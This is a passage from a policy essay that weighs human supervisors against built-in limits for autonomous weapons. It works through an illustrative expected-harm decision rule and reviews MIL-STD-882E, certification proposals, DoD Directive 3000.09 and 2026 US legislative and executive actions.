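|---|---|---|
| Empty magazine | 20 | 200 |
| Supervisor halts every copy after two minutes | 8 | 80 |
| Automatic shutdown after one minute | 4 | 40 |
| Automatic shutdown after three shots | 3 | 30 |

The total is 80 shots only if someone realises that the fault is shared and halts all ten weapons together. A supervisor who instead takes two minutes to diagnose and stop each weapon in turn will stop the first after 8 shots and the second after 16. The other eight will be empty before the supervisor can stop them. The ten weapons will then have fired 184 shots, only 16 fewer than the 200 they would have fired with no intervention.

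In this example, a three-shot limit limits the damage more than a supervisor who reacts in two minutes. But it would also stop a weapon that was working properly. A battery with that limit could fire at only three of six real incoming missiles. A tight shot limit therefore suits a drone hunting for vehicles better than it suits the Phalanx, because a drone that stops too early usually just misses a chance to attack.

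A software limit can fail in every copy of a weapon at once. If the error is in the program that counts the shots, all ten weapons may exceed the three-shot limit and fire until they are empty. Loading each weapon with three missiles instead of 20 is a cruder limit, but a software error can't override it. The army can also launch fewer copies at once. If it sends two with 20 missiles each and waits to find out what they attacked before sending the rest, a shared fault can cause at most 40 wrongful engagements before anyone can notice it.

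### Is the person who sets the limits a fail-safe?

Boulanin and colleagues count limits set in advance as a form of human control, which is reasonable because a person chooses them and can take time to think and consult a map. Unlike a supervisor, a limit does not become less reliable late in a long watch, and a limit built into the weapon works without a radio link.

After launch, however, the officer who set the limits can't act as a human fail-safe by halting or changing the weapon. Suppose the officer launches a munition at 14:00 to search the road for 30 minutes, with the link jammed. At 14:05 a blocked bridge forces an allied column onto that road. The officer hears about it at 14:06, when the munition still has 24 minutes left to search. The limits ensure that it attacks at most one vehicle, on this road and before 14:30, but they don't prevent that vehicle from being an allied one.

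In 1999, an F-15E crew steered its weapon away from a Serbian church because an officer could still act on what he saw. The 1999 incident shows the same gap. An area limit would not have protected the church, because headquarters had supplied the coordinates. A list of protected buildings might have, if somebody had put the church on it.

The officer on the road can no longer control the weapon, but has one way left to control its environment. If they can reach the allied column by radio or messenger, they can turn it back, which could save it. This would not help a family driving home, because nobody knows how to contact them.

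Shorter flights also restore some of the missing control. An officer who replaces one 30-minute flight with six five-minute flights makes a new decision before each launch. If something changes at a random moment during a flight, the munition has on average two and a half minutes left to search instead of 15. Shorter flights require more launches and leave gaps in coverage, and they would be very expensive if the munition can't land and fly again.

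Boulanin and colleagues accept that live supervision may be unnecessary in a few narrow cases, when a weapon attacks only objects and the other controls make its effects certain enough. For weapons that attack people, they think some live human control is probably always needed, because a person can surrender at any moment. They also insist that decisions made during design can't replace judgement about a particular attack. An engineer can build in a maximum flight time years in advance, but only the officer launching the munition can know that the bridge is likely to close this afternoon and set a shorter limit.

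## How should the choice between a human fail-safe and residual risk be made?

A supervisor can respond to events that nobody foresaw when setting a weapon's limits. But supervisors also block some correct attacks, and people can die as a result. To choose between a human fail-safe and the residual risk, a military has to compare the harm a supervisor would prevent with the harm from blocked attacks, using the same unit for both.

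### A rule for a single engagement

Suppose a weapon has picked a target and is about to fire. Whether a supervisor helps depends on six quantities:

- p is the machine's error rate, the probability that the engagement is wrongful.
- c is the supervisor's catch rate.
- h is the harm that a wrongful engagement does.
- f is the supervisor's false-stop rate.
- m is the harm that follows when the supervisor stops a correct engagement.
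- d is the cost of the delay that supervision adds.

Without a supervisor, the average harm from errors is ph. With one, it is p(1 − c)h from the errors that get through, plus (1 − p)fm from the correct attacks that the supervisor stops, plus d. The supervisor therefore reduces expected harm when

pch > (1 − p)fm + d.

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the harm the supervisor causes. In the two cases below, harm is measured in deaths, every death counts equally, and d is zero. The numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real weapon.

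A warship's missile-defence computer reports an incoming missile, and 1% of such reports are wrong. Firing on a wrong report kills the two airmen in a friendly jet, while a missile that gets through kills 100 sailors. With only seconds to look, the human supervisor catches half of the errors but also stops 10% of the correct shots. On average, the supervisor saves 0.01 lives per engagement (0.01 × 0.5 × 2) and loses 9.9 (0.99 × 0.1 × 100).

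For **a munition over a city**, the error rate is again 1%, but a wrongful attack kills five civilians. If the supervisor stops a correct attack, the enemy vehicle survives and kills a friendly soldier one time in ten, so m is 0.1. The supervisor has longer to look and catches 80% of the errors, but still stops 10% of correct attacks. On average, supervision saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.04 lives per engagement and loses 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099.

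The supervisor causes far more harm than they prevent on the ship, but prevents about four times as much harm as they cause over the city. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse the result.

| Input | Ship: assumed value | Supervisor becomes worthwhile | City: assumed value | Supervisor stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate p | 0.01 | above 0.91 | 0.01 | below 0.0025 |
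| Catch rate c | 0.5 | never | 0.8 | below 0.20 |
| Harm of a wrongful engagement h | 2 | above 1,980 | 5 | below 1.24 |
| False-stop rate f | 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.1 | above 0.40 |
| Harm of a wrongful stop m | 100 | below 0.10 | 0.1 | above 0.40 |
| Cost of delay d | 0 | never | 0 | above 0.03 |

The answer for the ship under missile attack stays the same under any single plausible change, but it reverses in a different situation. Suppose the same ship is near a civil airport on a quiet day, and half of the aircraft that its computer labels hostile are airliners, each carrying 290 people, the number killed on Iran Air flight 655. The supervisor would then save an average of 72.5 lives per engagement and lose 5. So the ship needs a setting that lets its crew switch between supervision and autonomy.

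If delay does no harm, whether a supervisor is worth having depends only on the ratio of the catch rate, c, to the false-stop rate, f. Over the city, the catch rate has to be at least twice the false-stop rate, and here it is eight times. Even a supervisor who approves nearly everything, catching 20% of errors and wrongly stopping 1% of correct attacks, would be worth having. On the ship under attack, the ratio would have to be about 5,000, which no crew could achieve.

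The rule compares two ways of using a weapon and leaves out the option of not using it. Over the city, forgoing an attack would result in an average of 0.099 deaths, compared with 0.05 for an attack with the unsupervised munition and about 0.02 with the supervised one. But if the error rate were 10%, even the supervised munition would result in 0.109 deaths per engagement, compared with 0.09 for not attacking, so the army should not use the munition.

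### What the averages hide

Testers usually have only an upper limit for p. For the munition, 299 clean flights put that limit at 1 in 100, but the break-even point over the city is about 1 in 400. Ruling out a higher p would take about 1,200 clean flights.

Until then, keeping a supervisor who isn't needed is a safer mistake than removing one who is. Over 5,000 engagements, keeping the supervisor leads to about 48 extra deaths if the true error rate is 1 in 10,000. Removing the supervisor leads to about 150 extra deaths if the rate is 1 in 100, and about 950 if new terrain or enemy tricks raise it to 5%. An army might be 80% sure that the rate is 1 in 1,000 and think there is a 20% chance that it is 1 in 50. The weighted average is about 1 in 200, so the army should keep the supervisor even though the supervisor is probably unnecessary.

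The people estimating p may also want a particular answer. Scharre recalls that when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and its managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger. For the munition, an army would keep the supervisor if it used the engineers' figure but not if it used the managers'.

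Averages also don't show whether faults are shared. The rule gives the same weight to a 1% chance of killing 500 people at once as to 100 unrelated attacks that each have a 1% chance of killing five. A government may reasonably fear the first more, since it can lose an ally over a single disaster. When munitions share a fault, a supervisor's power to ground the rest after the fault appears in one is also worth more than the catch rate suggests.

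The same reasoning applies to the ship, whose supervisor causes so many deaths by vetoing individual shots. A supervisor who switched the system off only after it had clearly fired at a friendly aircraft would almost never stop a correct shot. The ship can have this kind of fail-safe without a veto, provided that its crew reacts faster than Gettysburg's did.

There is no agreed way to estimate the expected deaths from escalation. Suppose a wrongful shot from the ship could start a war that kills 100,000 people. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, it adds 10 deaths to h and the answer stays the same. If the chance is 1 in 50, it adds 2,000 and the answer reverses. In a crisis, no one could say with confidence which figure was closer. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) notes that an adversary may be unable to tell whether a machine's action was intended and may feel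 it has to assume hostility, which is a reason to think the chance might be high.

The people who bear the risk may also not be the people who accept it. Suppose the munition's error rate is 1 in 1,000. Over 5,000 engagements, a supervisor would save about 20 civilians, but about 50 more soldiers would die. If all lives count equally, the army should remove the supervisor, but it would then be protecting its own soldiers by endangering residents without asking them. Imposing this risk is easier to justify on the ship, because the defence that endangers the airmen also protects the carrier they land on. An army can also change the answer by weighting lives differently. If it counts a civilian as a tenth of a soldier, supervision over the city no longer looks worthwhile even at the original error rate of 1%.

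Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, separate the size of a risk from a community's appetite for it. They adapt a framework from climate-change assessment that describes risk in terms of four things:

- hazard, such as the size of the warhead
- exposure, meaning who and what is within reach
- vulnerability, such as whether people are able to leave
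- response, such as a remote shutdown

This is more informative than a single number for h, because two districts with equal populations face different risks if one contains a hospital full of patients who can't be moved. They also ask how good the evidence behind each probability is, which can't be seen from a single value of p. But their framework doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. They would leave that to a forum of everyone concerned, and they admit that it is hard to decide who belongs to the relevant community when the risk crosses borders. The residents of an enemy city bear much of the risk and seem the least likely to be included.

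### How the American safety standard ranks risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out an official method for ranking such risks and covers hazards in all kinds of military equipment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version of September 2023 as current.

An assessor gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level. "Catastrophic" covers any death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Lesser injuries and losses are "marginal" or "negligible". The assessor then reads the risk level for that severity and probability from a matrix.

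| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defines the levels mostly in words, such as "occasional" for something likely to happen sometime in the life of an item. A briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, gives example figures from an older edition, in which "occasional" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and "remote" means between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. On that scale, 300 clean flights would support "occasional" at best, which is a High risk for a munition that could kill someone. Lowering the risk rating to Serious would take about 3,000 clean flights, and lowering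 it to Medium would take about three million.

The matrix is a poor fit for autonomous weapons even when the error rate is known. One death and 290 deaths both count as catastrophic, so a munition that can hit one wrong target gets the same severity as a drone that can hit 20. The probability levels are also ambiguous for a weapon that flies only once. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a wrongful attack is unlikely in the life of any one munition, which matches the wording for "remote", but it will happen about 50 times in a stock of 5,000, which matches the wording for "probable".

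The Department of Defense also acknowledges that historical data cannot give the probability that a particular software function will fail. Assessors therefore determine how rigorously engineers must develop and test the software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The highest of the five control categories covers software that runs potentially dangerous hardware when no person or other safeguard could detect a fault and intervene in time.

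Under this scheme, a supervisor could move a weapon into a lower category. But the definition seems to depend on whether the supervisor can intervene, not on how often intervention works, so a supervisor who catches 20% of errors might count as much as one who catches 80%. The required engineering work also gives confidence only that the software meets its specification, which provides little assurance that it will recognise tanks correctly.

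Another NDIA briefing quotes a military handbook's cautious approach to missing evidence. In a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes), analysts set the probability of a software error to 1 unless some analysis supports a lower figure. With p = 1, the decision rule would always favour a supervisor if delay does no harm. It would also favour not using the weapon at all, so the assumption is better treated as a reason to gather evidence than as an estimate.

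The standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, then warnings, and only then turn to procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, the Department advises against relying on procedures and training alone. A human fail-safe depends heavily on warnings, procedures and training, so it ranks near the bottom, below design changes such as a smaller magazine. That seems right, because crews have often missed errors, while an empty magazine reliably stops a weapon.

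Revision of the safety standard has been slow. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The resulting amendment defined civilian harm and added it to the requirements that programmes must identify, but Hales lists no change to the severity categories or the matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might draft a successor. Some offices are already adapting the standard themselves. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes such work by an Army aviation and missile safety office.

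The Department defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so even a perfect matrix would not determine how much risk is too much.

### Comparing the machine with soldiers

One possible limit is the error rate of the people the weapon would replace. The roboticist Ronald Arkin favours this comparison, and summed up his position in the title of a 2015 article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, so Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature*.

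People make terrible mistakes. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes one in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In April 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on board who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

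The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) cites a 1993 study of air-defence officers who ignored base rates, paid too little attention to how reliable their sources were, and mostly remembered evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. Heller doubts that training can remove such biases, although the West Point cadets' results suggest that selection or training may help with some of them. His claim that autonomous weapons will inevitably come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do is a prediction, not a test result.

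Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, made such a mistake himself and draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction. But he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, because he believes software can match patterns but cannot judge intent. His example is a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

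His argument about intent is persuasive for weapons that attack people, but his own case is better evidence for using a machine to check a person. The decision rule also applies when a machine checks a person, with p as the platoon leader's error rate and c as the share of those errors that the software catches.

Arkin's comparison is relevant to whether an army should replace soldiers with a machine, but it does not settle whether the machine should have a supervisor. Suppose soldiers over the city attack the wrong target 5% of the time and the munition 1%. The munition is better, but a supervisor would still cut its expected harm from 0.05 to 0.02 deaths per engagement. Heller's evidence of bias is a reason to expect supervisors to catch few of the wrong attacks, but even a biased supervisor can be worth having if they rarely stop correct ones.

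### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings would replace human control of each attack with "meaningful human certification." A senior official would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. Separately, engineers would have to prove that the weapon can find that target and respect the rules of engagement better than people could in similar circumstances. She thinks militaries would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

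She argues that the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. It navigates by comparing the scene with a stored map, without machine learning, and hits more accurately than a pilot. She thinks no current system qualifies for moving targets. She shows image-recognition software failing on a school bus on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions. She also admits that engineers don't yet know how to certify such software. Recognition software has improved since she wrote in 2019, but Shaya's results on new scenes suggest that recognition failures remain a problem.

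Heller supports certification because programmers and the officers who launch a weapon make their decisions in advance, when they can think slowly, consult others and rest, while a supervisor has to judge under pressure. This advantage is real but limited, as one of Cummings's own cases shows. In May 1999, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Planners had time to check, but they used faulty maps and their review missed the error. The bombs went where the planners sent them, so certifying the weapon would not have helped. A few weeks earlier, by contrast, a live operator had saved the Serbian church.

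A good certification programme can still save lives. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy began to certify the design, materials, construction and testing of its submarines. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. According to congressional testimony that Scharre cites, it lost one in the next 40 years, and that one had not been certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could match this discipline. Submar
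ines are also certified to withstand water pressure, which doesn't adapt as an enemy would.

Certification and supervision are less opposed than their advocates suggest. Rearranging the decision rule gives the error rate below which a supervisor does more harm than good:

p* = (fm + d) / (ch + fm).

Certification is then a way of showing that the error rate p is below the threshold p*. For the munition over the city, that means showing an error rate below 1 in 400 in the conditions of use. For the ship under missile attack, p* is 91%, so almost any working system would qualify to fire without a human veto.

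*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that a state has a moral duty to test such weapons before any war begins. The argument draws on the just war tradition, which concerns when and how a state may fight. Preparing for war is justified because it protects people, but a state must prepare in ways that reduce the risk of unjust wars and unjust killing. It must therefore test weapons rigorously before deploying them, including a comparison with alternatives that use a person or no AI. It must also avoid frightening rivals into fielding untested weapons, for instance by publishing how it tests and not boasting of a decisive advantage.

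This fills a gap in the decision rule, which takes p as given even if the army made no effort to measure it. The size of the possible mistakes over the city, roughly 50 to 150 lives in 5,000 engagements, gives some idea of how much testing the duty could justify. But "rigorous" has no fixed meaning. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* accepts that states may have to tolerate some risk of failure, as long as the system fails without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. A munition that attacks a tractor after misidentifying it with high confidence does not meet that condition.

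### Keeping a person wherever possible

Scharre starts from the opposite presumption, that the military need for an autonomous weapon must be very high to justify its risk, because he expects some failures however good the testing. A person can reject an absurd instruction, such as target coordinates that turn out to be their own base, while software hacked by an enemy would carry out the attack.

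Scharre supported this with an example from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who a year later founded a form of the game in which people and computers play as teams. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams played better than a person or a computer alone. He conceded in a footnote that a person adds nothing when there are only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, and he expected this to become true of slower and slower games until people added nothing at any speed. Chess programs have become much stronger since then, and a human partner would now probably add little even in a slow game.

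But Scharre's case for the fail-safe can be made without the chess analogy. Unlike a chess program, which has complete information about the board and rules that never change, a munition has only the data from its sensors. A supervisor with other information can therefore be useful even if the software is much better at recognising vehicles.

Scharre also thinks supervision is often less of a handicap than its critics assume. Jamming rarely cuts off all communication, so a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that is hard to jam. For weapons that attack people on foot, the seconds needed for approval hardly matter. In both cases d is small, and over a city h is large, so the decision rule favors supervision there.

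It supports Scharre less on what an uncrewed vehicle should do if it loses contact. He suggests that it might attack only targets a person has already approved, but use limited force to defend itself. If the vehicle is empty, stopping it from defending itself means losing a machine and perhaps a mission, but usually no lives directly. Self-defence could kill someone who approached by mistake, and an army would have to value the vehicle highly to justify that risk. Scharre himself suggests non-lethal measures against people who tamper with one.

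Scharre's preference for a human "whenever possible" is also too broad, because it includes supervisors whose catch rate is lower than their false-stop rate, and such a supervisor would make the munition over the city more dangerous overall. Scharre insists on training and a culture that expects operators to use their judgement, but armies would need to measure whether these produce a useful supervisor.

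### Uses that no error rate would justify

Some critics reject certain weapons however well they perform in tests. In 2021 the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A low measured error rate would not exempt a weapon from this ban if nobody could explain its performance. The objection is partly practical, since without an explanation there is little reason to expect the same performance in new conditions. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a very unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might be acceptable. This makes a ban hard to draft, but it doesn't weaken the case against using an unpredictable weapon over a city, where the effects are not negligible.

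Other critics object to machines killing people at all. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". He wanted a person to make a new decision each time force is used. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with more than 200 supporting organisations, says that such weapons reduce people to data points.

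Heller replies that a person has still decided to kill, because the machine makes no decisions and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. This argument works well for a weapon that follows written rules, but less well for a learned system, because nobody chose the pattern of pixels that it classifies as a fighter. An officer chose to launch the weapon but may not know why it attacked one person and not another.

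Accepting Heyns's view could lead to more deaths. If the munition over the city erred only once in 1,000 engagements, keeping the supervisor would mean fewer civilian deaths but more soldier deaths, for a net increase of about 30 deaths in 5,000 engagements. Someone who holds his view has to accept those extra deaths, or argue that soldiers should run more risk so that a person decides about every civilian. At an error rate of 1 in 100, keeping the supervisor both satisfies Heyns and saves lives. The disagreement would affect what an army should do over a city only once the army could show an error rate below about 1 in 400, and no published test comes close to showing that for weapons that have to tell fighters from civilians.

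## Who may accept the risk, and on what evidence?

Officials can use an estimated error rate to predict roughly how many wrongful engagements to expect, but somebody has to decide whether that number is acceptable. In the United States, a few senior Pentagon officials make that decision under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision, which started an argument about how much evidence those officials should need and whether anyone outside the Pentagon should have a say.

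### What the directive asks for

The Department of Defense requires tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. They are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly when it goes wrong.

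These duties continue after the weapon enters service. The armed forces have to collect data, retest the software after changes, and watch for new conditions that require more testing. As written, these duties cover much of what the Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook later recommended.

The directive doesn't put a number on "sufficient confidence", however, so it could mean 300 clean flights or 3,000. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but doesn't set any. A single threshold wouldn't suit all weapons. In the earlier examples, a supervisor became worthwhile at an error rate of 91% on the ship and 0.25% over the city. The directive rightly says that the standard of testing should match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But unless officials turn that principle into a number for each weapon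 before testing starts, they can call almost any result sufficient afterwards.

Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. The first comes before formal development, when the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. At this stage they judge a design and a set of plans. They check that the weapon will have limits on time and area, that the design takes account of bystanders, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

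The panel of three officials decides again before troops receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then, there should be test results from realistic conditions, trained operators, a way to monitor changes in use, and a full legal review. A working group that includes testers and lawyers advises the panel.

An approved weapon may need both reviews again after an update if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Retraining the munition's recogniser to cope with a new kind of netting changes the algorithm in response to a countermeasure, so a strict reader would require new reviews. But if every retraining needed approval from three senior officials, engineers would have one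 more reason to leave faults unfixed.

In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not extend to the testing requirements.

### Which weapons skip the senior reviews

Whether a weapon needs the reviews depends on its mode of operation and what it is for.

| Weapon | Senior reviews needed? |
|---|---|
| Munition that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
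| The same munition with an added mode in which it selects targets itself | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against attacking drones | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a base by firing at people | Yes |
| Supervised drone that hunts for enemy vehicles | Yes |
| Device that jams enemy radars without an operator | No |

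Weapons exempt from the reviews must still pass the ordinary tests. The decision rule supports some of these exemptions, since a veto on each shot would get many people killed on a ship under missile attack. But the exempt classes also include Patriot and Aegis, whose crews shot down the friendly and civilian aircraft described earlier. Those shootdowns alone don't show that the exemptions are a mistake, because both systems have been in service for decades and have had far more opportunities to fail than newer weapons.

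A stronger objection is that the exemption for defensive weapons assumes that supervision is effective. The Department defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It requires clear displays and trained operators, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often operators stop the weapon's errors. A weapon whose supervisor stops one error in five therefore gets the same exemption as one whose supervisor stops four in five.

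### Human judgment without approval of each attack

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever troops use force. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision, rejects the common reading that a person must approve each attack. The directive doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop," an omission he says was intentional, and it doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

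Horowitz defines human judgment as an informed decision by an accountable person before force is used. When a sailor switches the Phalanx gun to automatic, the commander has already authorised the ship's defence and the sailor has judged that the threat calls for automatic fire. Horowitz also imagines a missile that pilots could use when the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the attack, a pilot launches the missile, and its software finds a target. Nobody can recall the missile, but he points out that the same is true of existing radar-guided missiles, which have less capable seekers. He wants the Pentagon to stop using "loop" phrases such as "human in the loop" altogether, because they imply continuous oversight that even ordinary missiles don't have.

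The comparison works well for responsibility but less well for reliability, because a seeker that searches a wider area and chooses among more objects has more chances to choose wrongly. The officer who sent a munition down a road shortly before an allied column turned onto it had exercised human judgment in Horowitz's sense, since he or she was informed and accountable, but the column was still in danger. So the directive lets officials accept the residual risk instead of keeping a human fail-safe, as long as they do so deliberately.

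The Pentagon has since described its policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, though the official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon. Either way, a member of Congress who relied on the statement would think the rules are stricter than they are.

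### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directs the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that.

The memorandum still calls for "rigorous" testing and says that all the AI these agencies adopt must be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of its definitions are demanding. Robustness includes performing well "outside intended operating conditions", which tests within those conditions cannot establish. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this definition would rule out an AI-guided munition that nobody can stop once the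 enemy has jammed its link. The Pentagon's lawyers could answer that correction is "needed" only in some cases, or that a weapon's built-in limits provide it.

The new directive was due on 3 September, but the defence and intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. This order is odd, because the revised rules on evidence were due a month before the methods for collecting it.

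A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked what would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. He also warned that the United States depends on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and that an ally might withdraw both after an accident. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. The decision rule can easily miss this danger, which would raise both the probability of a wrongful engagement and the harm that follows.

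Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* points out that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, so it is hard to say what a looser version would change. A 90-day deadline for writing a policy doesn't by itself shorten any weapon's tests, so whether Gallego's fear is justified depends on what the revised policy says.

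No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Trump's memorandum does not require publication, so the Pentagon could have a new version that it has not released. Until one is published, the 2023 directive is the best public evidence of American policy.

People who know the directive disagree about how much it needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants its definitions updated but not replaced. Horowitz told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects any policy on AI to be out of date within six months. If he is right, annual reviews make sense, but by the same reasoning test results would also go out of date.

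### What Congress has proposed

On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would put much of the Pentagon's directive into law, which the Pentagon can't change on its own. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI, with continuous human oversight. It would require people to monitor autonomous weapons in service and keep a way to switch them off.

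The bill would also make approvals expire after three years. An expiry date makes sense because test evidence becomes outdated, although three years is a long time in a war where the enemy changes tactics every few months. Reviews would start before prototyping, earlier than under the directive, but would involve fewer people. The under secretary for research and engineering would carry out the reviews before prototyping and before fielding, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the second. The policy under secretary would no longer have to sign.

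An exception near the end of the bill deals directly with the choice between a fail-safe and residual risk. The defense secretary could field a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the weapon by objecting within 30 days. (The Supreme Court ruled against similar congressional vetoes in 1983, so this part might not survive a challenge.)

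This is a sensible comparison to require, because it measures the unsupervised weapon against a real supervised one rather than a perfect operator. The requirement would also be hard to meet honestly. The supervised munition over the city attacked the wrong target in 0.2% of engagements, because the machine erred 1% of the time and the supervisor caught four-fifths of the errors. An unsupervised weapon would need about 1,500 trials without attacking a wrong target to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 0.2%. The bill doesn't specify how much evidence the secretary needs, so a secretary could make the same finding after 50 trials.

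The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from the senior reviews but still requires them to be tested. The bill's exceptions exclude these weapons from its overall policy, and its testing requirements apply only to systems that the policy covers. As drafted, those requirements therefore don't seem to cover weapons like the Patriot or the unmonitored weapons that the secretary had found to be safer, though this may be unintended. The directive's own rules would still apply, unless the revision changed them.

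On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, using much of the Coons and Reed text with the Republican majority's agreement. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a weapon would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack, as well as fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also have to send its controllers enough data and keep records of how it selected targets.

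Requiring that a weapon allow supervision is weaker than requiring that someone supervise it. A manual control also doesn't work while the enemy is jamming the link. Engineers can log a learned recogniser's picture and score, but these records often won't explain why the software scored a tractor at 0.94.

The committee's most useful idea for testers may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported both their accidents and the wrongful engagements they stopped, analysts could start to estimate from real operations how often crews catch these errors, which nobody can do for the Patriot in Iraq. The reports would still miss some cases, because a crew that cancels an attack may never learn that the target was friendly.

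The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. The department would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it would face fewer specific requirements. In the autumn it was still unclear which of the Senate's provisions would be in the final law.

### Who would do the testing

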